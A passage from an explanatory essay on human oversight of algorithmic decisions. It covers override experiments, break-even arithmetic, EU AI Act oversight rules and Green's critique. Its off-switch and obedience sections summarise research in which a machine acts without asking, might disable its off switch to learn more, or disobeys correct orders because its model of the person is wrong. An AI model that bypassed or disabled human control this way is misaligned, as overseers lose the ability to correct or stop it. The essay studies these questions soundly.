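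Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task without showing participants any track record. Among participants choosing between the model and another person, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is therefore people's confidence in their own judgement.

Seeing an algorithm make mistakes may not always put people off. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people kept agreeing with a computer "expert system" even after they had seen it err.

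Later research gives little support to the idea that people dislike algorithms in general. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from consumer experiments with about 76,000 participants and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person judging a human would be more favourable than a random person judging an AI about 56% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that this aversion varies with context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it.

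The early finding that has held up best is that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its forecasts. Some evidence also suggests that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, but this effect probably depends on the task. General aversion to algorithms is too weak to explain why so many officials and workers override good systems.

### Radiologists and fact-checkers

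People can also fail to benefit from good advice without rejecting it. In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, more than 225 radiologists used an AI tool trained on about 250,000 X-rays. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, said in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025) that the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them. The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve.

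The researchers identified two errors behind this. Radiologists treated the AI's assessment as less accurate than it was and so moved too little towards it, which the researchers call AI neglect. Radiologists also treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

A simplified example shows the effect of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, and a faint shadow on an X-ray raises the chance to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The radiologist notices the shadow, and the AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is also 60%. The correct probability is still 60%, but a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence will multiply the odds by 1.5 again to get 2.25 to 1, or about 69%.

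These errors did the most damage when the AI was uncertain, and its advice then made radiologists less accurate than they would have been without it. When the AI was confident, especially that a patient did not have a disease, its advice made them more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless somebody can correct these errors, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

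Moehring and other colleagues found a different cause in an experiment with fact-checkers. The AI gave a probability that a statement was true, and people sometimes overrode it even when its confidence was 95%. When the AI's confidence was very high, people who saw its score did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they overestimated the value of their own information. The radiologists, in contrast, judged their own information about right but undervalued the AI's. Telling people how accurate the AI is might therefore help radiologists more than fact-checkers, who may also need to learn how often they themselves are wrong.

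### Recruiters with better and worse tools

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether an accurate tool can make people careless. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each, the first 12 for practice, and pick out candidates with strong maths skills. He built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so he knew which candidates were strong. Recruiters worked either alone or with a tool they knew to be right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time.

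| Tool's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

(The figures for recruiters with a tool combine the average for those without one and Dell'Acqua's estimates, which adjust for differences between recruiters.)

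Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did worse with the 85% tool than with the 75% tool because they relied on it and stopped paying attention. The evidence for this is mixed. Recruiters with the 85% tool did spend about 11 fewer seconds on each application, but the two groups' accuracy differed by only one percentage point, a gap that would often arise by chance (p = 0.5). The difference is larger on the measure that also counts recruiters' confidence in each decision, but is only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06).

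The recruiters with the 85% tool also spent about as long on each application as those with no tool, while those with the weaker tool worked unusually slowly. The results may therefore be stronger evidence that a mediocre tool keeps people alert than that a good one makes them careless.

The recruiters lost more accuracy by overriding the tool than through any lack of attention. Those with the 85% tool overrode it in about 26 of every 100 decisions and ended up roughly 11 points less accurate than the tool alone. This implies that they introduced about 18 mistakes for every 8 they corrected. More attention would have helped only if it had made their overrides much more accurate or much less frequent.

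Even the recruiters who knew their tool was right more than 99% of the time went against it in about 15% of decisions. Experienced recruiters gained less from this nearly perfect tool than inexperienced ones did, but they seemed to gain more from the weakest tool.

A stated accuracy figure is sometimes more useful. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether somebody earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and they did better if they were also told about the AI's performance. Those who saw either its confidence in each prediction or its accuracy for similar people were also better at judging when to trust it.

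### Comparing the pair with the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Pairs of people and AI lost accuracy in tasks that involved making a decision, and did relatively better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Combining the two tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. One possible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

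The 2024 review covered mostly older kinds of AI, but newer systems show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same team, covers 1,955 results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the earlier review. The margin of error around the new figure includes the old one, so the difference does not show that the problem is getting worse.

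The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs because researchers identify the better partner after seeing the results. If the two partners are about equally good, the winner's score is usually partly due to luck. This effect is small when one partner is clearly stronger.

A company that could let the AI decide alone needs to know whether its staff improve on the AI's results or make them worse. A county that must leave the decision to its workers, as in the Colorado trial, can ignore that comparison.

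### Fairness and personal treatment

Some people would object to an algorithm no matter how accurate it was. According to MIT Sloan, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, covers 163 studies in which people compared AI with humans. For each study, coders rated how capable AI seemed at the task and how much the task called for treating people as individuals.

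People preferred AI only if it seemed more capable than humans and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. For example, they were happy to let AI forecast a product's sales. Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that aversion occurs when either condition is missing. If a task seems to need personal treatment, even a large gain in accuracy meets only one condition.

People applying for benefits or facing a prison sentence may want somebody to listen to their circumstances, even if listening would not improve the forecast. Binns and colleagues used one such objection as the title of a 2018 study of perceived justice, "It's reducing a human being to a percentage". Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients objected to the practice of scoring every applicant, and a more accurate model would not have fully resolved that objection.

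A preference for human decisions is only indirect evidence of what people think is fair. A defendant might prefer a human judge, hoping for sympathy, while accepting that an algorithm would be fair. Someone might call an algorithm unfair because they assume it is inaccurate, and change their mind after seeing its results. To separate these reasons, researchers would have to tell people how accurate each method was and then ask specifically about fairness.

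People's reactions also depend on what the AI is for. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled results from more than 119,000 people and found that acceptance varied with the AI's capability, its role, the range of its expertise and how human it seemed. A survey about "AI" in general may therefore reveal little about how people would react to a particular score used by a particular office.

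### How far the results apply to officials

Few of these experiments involved government staff. The main exception is one by Logg and colleagues, who compared 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors, with 301 members of the public. Participants forecast business and world events, received advice and could then revise their forecasts. The professionals largely ignored the advice, and those advised by an algorithm made less accurate final forecasts than members of the public given the same advice.

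The professionals gave just as little weight to advice from human forecasters, so the reason seems to have been confidence in their own judgment more than aversion to algorithms. Accuracy was also tested on only three forecasts, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that happened.

The other experiments may not fully apply to officials. In the founding studies, participants had only the data the model had, so choosing their own forecasts was nearly always a mistake. A caseworker may know something that the model does not, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg. The experiments show that people sometimes reject a better forecaster, but they cannot show that a particular official was wrong to reject a model's forecast.

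The 2015 participants also made a single choice for all ten paid predictions. They could not follow the model for eight students and override it for two, so their choice is closer to abandonment than to an override. The experiments with radiologists, fact-checkers and recruiters are better evidence about overrides.

Officials also see fewer kinds of mistakes than laboratory participants did. Participants saw the right answer after every practice prediction, but bail judges find out only about mistaken releases, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released (the selective labels problem). If seeing an algorithm's mistakes puts judges off it, as it did participants in the 2015 experiments, judges could become harsher than the algorithm recommends, but none of these experiments tested this.

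Participants in the experiments also faced little blame for their choices. A participant who chose badly lost a few dollars and did not have to explain the decision to voters or a court. Participants therefore had no use for the political cover that a recommendation seems to have given Kentucky's judges.

The experiments may tell us more about front-line staff than about the people in charge. In the 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger's predictions than against their own, and the researchers suggested that aversion may be stronger among people whose judgement the algorithm threatens to replace. A caseworker or judge is in that position, but a mayor or agency head is usually choosing between an algorithm and somebody else's judgement, so they should find the algorithm easier to accept. Yet senior officials set the systems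 aside in Illinois, Flint and Amsterdam. They were responding to pressures that the participants did not face, such as residents' complaints, children's deaths and evidence of bias.

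## When the right to override improves results: the theory

In most of the experiments, people overrode good advice too often. But even overrides that are usually wrong can be worth allowing if the few errors they catch are serious enough. Simple arithmetic shows how often they need to be right.

### Break-even precision

Suppose that correcting an error gains *G* and spoiling a correct decision loses *L*. If a share *p* of overrides correct an error, the average override is worth

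*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is above zero only when

*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even precision, the share of overrides that must correct a real error for overriding to do more good than harm.

If a system makes the right yes-or-no decision in 900 of 1,000 cases and an overseer overrides 100 of its decisions at random, about 90 of those overrides replace a right decision and 10 replace a wrong one. The number of correct decisions falls to 900 − 90 + 10 = 820. When all mistakes matter equally, overrides improve results only if more than half of them correct errors, and here only a tenth do. The recruiters with the 85% accurate tool also fell short, since they corrected about 8 mistakes for every 18 they introduced, a precision of 31%. Their overrides would have improved results only if a typical corrected mistake mattered more than 2.25 times (18 ÷ 8)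 as much as a typical new one.

One kind of mistake often costs far more than the other. If missing a failing machine part costs 20 times as much as a needless inspection, an overseer who orders extra inspections breaks even when 1 in 21 of them (about 5%) finds a fault. An overseer who cancels inspections that the system recommended must be right 20 times in 21 (about 95%) to break even. An organisation that reports a single success rate for all its overrides could therefore be hiding that one type is beneficial and the other very harmful.

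A 5% threshold is so low that random overrides might meet it. If 10% of the parts the system passed were failing, inspecting some of them at random would improve results. But that would be a sign that the system's cut-off was wrong, and moving the cut-off would do more good than relying on overrides. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) derives the same ratio of costs as the best cut-off for acting in the first place. If a system with accurate probabilities already orders an inspection whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1 in 21, random extra inspections cannot improve results, and the overseer needs information the system lacks to do better.

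Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence that the overseer needs. If the system is right with probability *a*, the odds that it is wrong are (1 − *a*) to *a* before the overseer adds anything. An override pays when the overseer's evidence is more than

(*L* ÷ *G*) × *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

times as likely to turn up when the system is wrong as when it is right. With equal stakes, that is 9 times for a system that is right 90% of the time and 99 times for one that is right 99% of the time. Professor Glotz's broken leg easily passes either test. A vague unease that an overseer feels in half of the cases where the system is wrong, and in a quarter of those where it is right, has a ratio of only 2.

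The same formula suggests giving people the cases in which the system is least confident. When it is 95% confident, overriding it requires evidence that is 19 times as likely if the system is wrong as if it is right, but at 60%, 1.5 times is enough. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) reached this policy for fact-checking, with the AI deciding the cases in which it is confident and people deciding the rest. Once they had divided the cases this way, showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing.

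An overseer's average precision can also hide a group of harmful overrides. Suppose an overseer makes 80 overrides with equal stakes, 40 based on specific facts and 40 on hunches. If 36 of the fact-based overrides and 12 of the hunches are right, overall precision is 60%, above the 50% needed to break even. But the hunches spoil 28 decisions and correct only 12, so the overseer would do better without them.

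The formula leaves out the cost of the overseer's time and assumes that each decision is either right or wrong. It also takes the system's recommendations as given, although a designer could change them to suit the people who receive them. McLaughlin and Spiess split the result of an assisted decision into the result if everyone followed the recommendations and the gain or loss when people depart from them. In an online experiment, they gave people recommendations for 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that recommendations would sway people only where they were unsure. People who used it did better than both people without help and any of the algorithms alone.

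### Naive advice weighting

Break-even precision is easiest to reach when people override only where they know something that the system does not. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, found that people instead tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they have useful private information. The paper calls this naive advice weighting. As a result, people rely on the algorithm too much when they have important information it lacks, and too little when they don't.

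Suppose a shop manager forecasts sales of 20 products, and an algorithm predicts that each will sell 100 units. The algorithm is right about 18 of them, while the manager's own guesses for those 18 are each off by 20 units. The other two products will sell 200 units each because of a local festival that the manager knows about but that isn't in the algorithm's data.

| How the manager forecasts | Error on 18 ordinary products | Error on 2 festival products | Total error |
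|---|---|---|---|
| Own forecast every time | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| Algorithm every time | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Halfway between the two every time | 180 | 100 | 280 |
| Own forecast for festival products only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, no fixed weight on the manager's forecasts beats following the algorithm, because any weight adds more error on the ordinary products than it removes on the other two. The manager's knowledge helps only if it changes the forecasts for those two products and no others.

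Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products. Naive weighting increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, people learned which facts the algorithm took into account, though not how it used them, and their errors fell by 25%. This makes sense because people need to know what the algorithm has already used to tell which of their facts are private. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, which cut errors by 34%.

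Averaging would beat either forecast if the manager's errors and the algorithm's were about the same size and unrelated, because some would cancel out. But a fixed weight is harmful when the person's knowledge is much more valuable in some cases than in others, as it is with broken legs. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) likewise starts from a person who has private information but may combine it badly with the AI's. In its model, the benefit of the AI's advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. A person who overlooks the overlap may count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did.

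### Why overseers may never learn that they are wrong

People could learn when to override by seeing how their past overrides turned out, but an override can prevent them from finding out whether it was right. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models somebody who supervises a machine without knowing whether it is better or worse than they are. The paper's example is a doctor deciding whether patients need a biopsy. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only if they order the biopsy. Otherwise, their opinion of the machine stays the same.

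The following figures, which are invented, satisfy the model's assumptions.

| | Share of diseased patients identified | Share of healthy patients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Better machine | 90% | 10% |
| Doctor | 75% | 15% |
| Worse machine | 60% | 20% |

Suppose the machine is the better one, 5% of patients have the disease, and the doctor trusts the machine enough to order a biopsy exactly when it recommends one. Out of 1,000 patients, 45 biopsies will find the disease and 95 will not. Each success multiplies the doctor's odds that this is the better machine by 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), and each false alarm halves them (10 ÷ 20). The 95 false alarms far outweigh the 45 successes, so the doctor loses faith in a machine that is better than the doctor. Much of the evidence in its favour is among the patients who had no biopsy, where it missed only 5 people with the disease and the worse machine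 would have missed 20.

When the doctor's trust has fallen far enough, they go back to their own judgement and order biopsies for some patients whom the machine would have cleared. Most of those patients turn out to be healthy, so the doctor's trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can go on forever if few enough cases need action. With these figures the limit is about 16% of patients, as long as the doctor's choice in a disagreement depends on how much they trust the machine. Above the limit, the doctor eventually recognises that the machine is better.

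The doctor can also make the opposite mistake and become permanently convinced that the worse machine is the better one. This can happen if more than about 36% of patients have the disease, because so many of the machine's alarms turn out to be correct and nobody checks the patients it wrongly cleared.

A doctor who based every decision on their own judgement, but recorded the machine's recommendation for each patient who had a biopsy, would always eventually learn how accurate the machine was. An agency could get a similar benefit by running a new system for a while before showing its advice to anyone.

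The trap depends on the doctor learning only from biopsies. A more careful doctor could also count the recommendations. In the example, the better machine calls for 140 biopsies per 1,000 patients and the worse one for 220, so the totals would soon show which machine the doctor had. But the doctor would need to know the error rates of both kinds of machine, and few overseers do. A missed disease also tends to become apparent later, unlike a judge's mistaken detention. Still, the model can explain persistent overriding without assuming a dislike of machines, as ESMT Berlin (2023), the researchers' business school, pointed out when it announced the work.

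An outside auditor may not be able to tell who is right either. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) gives an example in which an official repeatedly chooses between a safe option that pays 2 and a risky one that pays 3 or 1, while an adviser, which could be an algorithm, recommends one or the other. They agree on the safe option in a third of cases and on the risky one in another third, where it pays 3 four times out of five. In the remaining third, the adviser recommends the risky option and the official chooses the safe one.

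An auditor who sees only the choices and their results cannot tell whether the official was right to refuse the risky option, however long the record, because this record would look the same either way. If the risky option would have paid 3 in 80% of the disputed cases, it was worth 2.6 on average, and the official was wrong to refuse it. If it would have paid 3 in only 40% of them, it was worth 1.8, and the official was right.

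Babichenko suggests asking both parties to forecast the result of whichever option the official chooses, then comparing their squared errors. This would help in many settings but would not fully resolve the example. If the adviser is better informed there, it is only in cases where the official chose the safe option, so the two sets of forecasts would be equally accurate. Letting each party make some of the decisions would work better because it would reveal the risky option's results.

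### The off-switch game

A risk score has no control over whether anyone overrides it, but a more capable machine might. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when such a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. In their game, the machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to the person, where *U* could be positive or negative, and it has three choices:

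1. It can act at once, bypassing the person.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the machine off.

A perfectly rational person who knows *U* will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting is then worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as much as acting at once or switching off, and more than either if the action could be good or bad.

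For example, suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1.

| Machine's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Act at once | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 |
| Wait for a perfect overseer | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |

If the overseer stops every bad action but also blocks a share *b* of the good ones, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − *b*), which is more than 0.4 as long as *b* is below about 56%. The overseer can therefore block more than half of the good actions before supervision makes results worse. This limit is equivalent to the break-even precision. Stopping a bad action gains 5 and blocking a good one loses 1, so at least one stop in six has to be justified. When the overseer blocks 56% of the good actions, it stops 0.5 good actions for every 0.1 bad ones, so one stop in six is justified.

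An overseer who also lets some bad actions through has less room for error. If they misjudge good and bad actions equally often, supervision improves results only when that error rate is below about 36%. Deciding by coin toss would be worth 0.2, half as much as leaving the machine alone.

The overseer also has less room for error when the machine is more certain that its action is good. If the chance of a bad action falls from 10% to 1%, acting at once is worth 0.94 and waiting for a perfect overseer is worth 0.99, so an overseer who blocks more than about 5% of good actions does more harm than good. At the extreme, a machine that is certain of the action's value has a reason to wait only if the person never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

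They also derive a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

*σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*,

where *c* is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess, and *s* measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its true value. If the person's decisions had nothing to do with *U*, *s* would be zero and the switch would be no more useful than a random power cut. More uncertainty in the machine strengthens the case for waiting, provided that the person's decisions carry some information.

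A machine that is too confident will be difficult to correct, but one that is too uncertain will be poor at selecting which actions to propose. The loss from too much uncertainty grows with the number of actions the machine could choose from.

Much of the later work relaxes the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original's bell curve and pattern of human error are usually unrealistic, and solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that an earlier reformulation left out the machine's learning about human preferences, and recasts the game to include it. The original also assumes that asking the person has no drawbacks, that the game has only one round, and that the person is the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn about *U* another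 way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide.

The least realistic assumption is that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when that assumption fails. A person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

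| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person with the same goals as the assistant can be better off if it sometimes acts without asking.

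Telling the person more can solve this problem. If the assistant reported which type of code it had, the person could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always leave the decision to the person if it can pass on everything it has observed. In some versions of the game, however, giving the person more information, but not all of it, makes the machine's best policy less deferential.

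All these versions assume that the machine is trying to benefit the person. A machine with some other goal would have no such reason to wait, no matter how uncertain it was about what the person wanted.

### Obedience and a wrong model of human preferences

A machine that is trying to benefit a person can still go wrong if it misunderstands what they care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a machine that obeys every order with one that may disobey. The second machine uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of the available actions, then picks the action that scores best on that estimate.

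If a person sometimes gives mistaken orders and the machine's model of the person is correct, the best machine disobeys some orders and does better on average than an obedient one. Early on, when it has little evidence about the person, a simple version of this machine follows nearly every order. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are right. The more often the person errs, the more the machine can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn from the person's orders.

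A wrong model can reverse this result. Suppose a car can take three roads, and the passenger orders the coastal one because it has the best views. The car's model includes only journey time and tolls, and the coastal road is exactly midway between the other two on both. No matter how the car weighs time against tolls, one of the other roads scores at least as well, so it treats the order as a mistake. Repeating the order cannot correct this, because views are missing from the model.

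In simulations with ten possible actions, machines that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a machine that obeyed every order. Machines with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way for the machine to detect that it is missing features. With a common estimation method (maximum likelihood), a machine with the right features should agree with almost any order if it has seen only that one. It can therefore obey for a trial period of, say, ten orders and check whether each order would have made sense by itself. If many would not, the machine is probably missing features and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing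 and made no difference otherwise.

The proofs assume that the person knows their own preferences, that those preferences stay fixed, and that mistakes are random and rarer when more is at stake. Real overseers often make the same mistake repeatedly, as Boston's inspectors may have done by favouring older restaurants. A machine could treat such a habit as a preference and learn to repeat it, or treat a real concern as a habit and override the person when they were right.

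## What the evidence means for human oversight as a safeguard

In these models, designers choose how far the machines defer to people. The EU's AI Act will soon limit that choice by requiring human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a system can qualify either because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers (Annex I), or because it serves a sensitive purpose in an area such as education, asylum or criminal justice (Annex III). The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

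### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online guide to the Act. A company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
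2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the system is for policing, migration, border control or asylum and the law considers this disproportionate. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

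None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Article 14, without changing its wording, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to the Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare office could therefore keep using an existing risk score for more than three years before Article 14 applied to it.

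The same regulation relaxed some requirements. For Annex I products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where other safety law gives at least equal protection. Organisations must support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they reach any particular level of knowledge. The separate duty to choose competent overseers remains.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They found little in the Act's drafting history to explain why it leaves out others, such as algorithm aversion. The omission is strange because most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, Boston's restaurant inspectors and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment got worse results by overriding good advice. If training warns people like them only about relying too much on a system, they may override it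 even more.

Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone can enforce the rule on automation bias. The supplier has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but the bias arises among the customer's staff. To prove that an overseer relied on a system too much, a regulator would need to know what the right decision was, and in many cases nobody can establish that.

### Governments' reliance on human control

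Other governments have similar rules. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State allows some government uses of facial recognition only if people review high-impact decisions. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

Politicians now also want humans to control far more powerful AI. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. The first is that AI should follow human wishes and people should be able to detect faults and intervene. The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.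 Britain hopes to secure agreement on them as a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency.

The first guardrail depends on people noticing that something is wrong, but Allegheny's call screeners failed to notice for more than two years that their software was displaying faulty scores. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The Institute plans to publish details of new international standards. So far, governments have set human control as a goal without a proven method of achieving it.

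### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green of the University of Michigan, the best-known critic of such rules, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Some restrict fully automated decisions, others require that staff keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human oversight. None of the strictest policies defines "meaningful", but they generally call for overseers to be free to override the system, to understand it, and to weigh all the relevant information without relying on the system.

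Green argues that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Overrides usually make decisions worse. Explanations of how an algorithm works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. London police officers checking a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Overseeing an algorithm is also harder than the task it replaced. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

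Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign that the human's role is a sham. Suppose a system gets 3% of yes-or-no decisions wrong and an overseer, anxious to seem independent, overrides 10%. Even if the overseer catches every mistake, 7 of every 10 overrides will replace a correct decision with a wrong one. The share of overrides that correct an error can never be higher than the system's error rate divided by the override rate. Officials who push for more overrides of an accurate system may therefore cause more errors.

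Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change the sentence, and if the score may change it, the judge's discretion does not resolve the court's concerns about the score's accuracy.

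The rules can also shift blame onto staff with little power. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Sele and Chugunova's experiment somewhat supports the idea that oversight creates a false sense of security. According to Oxford Law Blogs, participants who could adjust the advice were more confident in their predictions, although their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

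The evidence on overrides has become more mixed since Green wrote. The trials in Larimer and Northampton counties suggest that child protection staff can make good use of a score they are free to ignore, and bankers with the final say over AI investment advice did no harm. Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms holds in many settings, including the bail court, but is too strong as a general rule.

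### Testing oversight before adoption

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the right division of work between people and the algorithm depends on how much the decision needs individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which an agency should establish through rigorous, public testing.

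| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

Under this scheme, Flint should have let the model decide where crews dug first, because the choice needed little discretion and the model was good at it. Sentencing in Virginia needed a lot of discretion, because judges were also weighing blame.

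An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would first have to show that they can. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then laboratory tests with the staff who would use the tool. If the results were good, the agency would publish a report and seek approval from the public or an elected body. After adopting the tool, it would keep monitoring how staff used it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar approval process for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use until the council has discussed it in public and approved it.

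Amsterdam came close to following this procedure with its welfare fraud model, but the model performed worse on real applications than in internal tests. A test with members of the public could mislead in the other direction, because they lack the private information a caseworker may have. Small field trials are therefore a better basis for the final decision than laboratory results.

The procedure also puts the burden of proof on the algorithm. If the evidence is inconclusive, Green would usually leave the decision to people, whose judgment may also be untested. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. Green notes that rejecting an algorithm doesn't have to mean keeping the status quo, but his procedure wouldn't require an agency to look for a better alternative.

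### The case for keeping a right to override

The oldest defence of overrides is that they protect people whose cases a model scores wrongly. Green himself sets out the case for discretion, which is that public policies have vague and conflicting aims, and officials meet unforeseen situations to which a fixed rule cannot adapt. One example is the Allegheny report that scored 20 although the child was already in custody.

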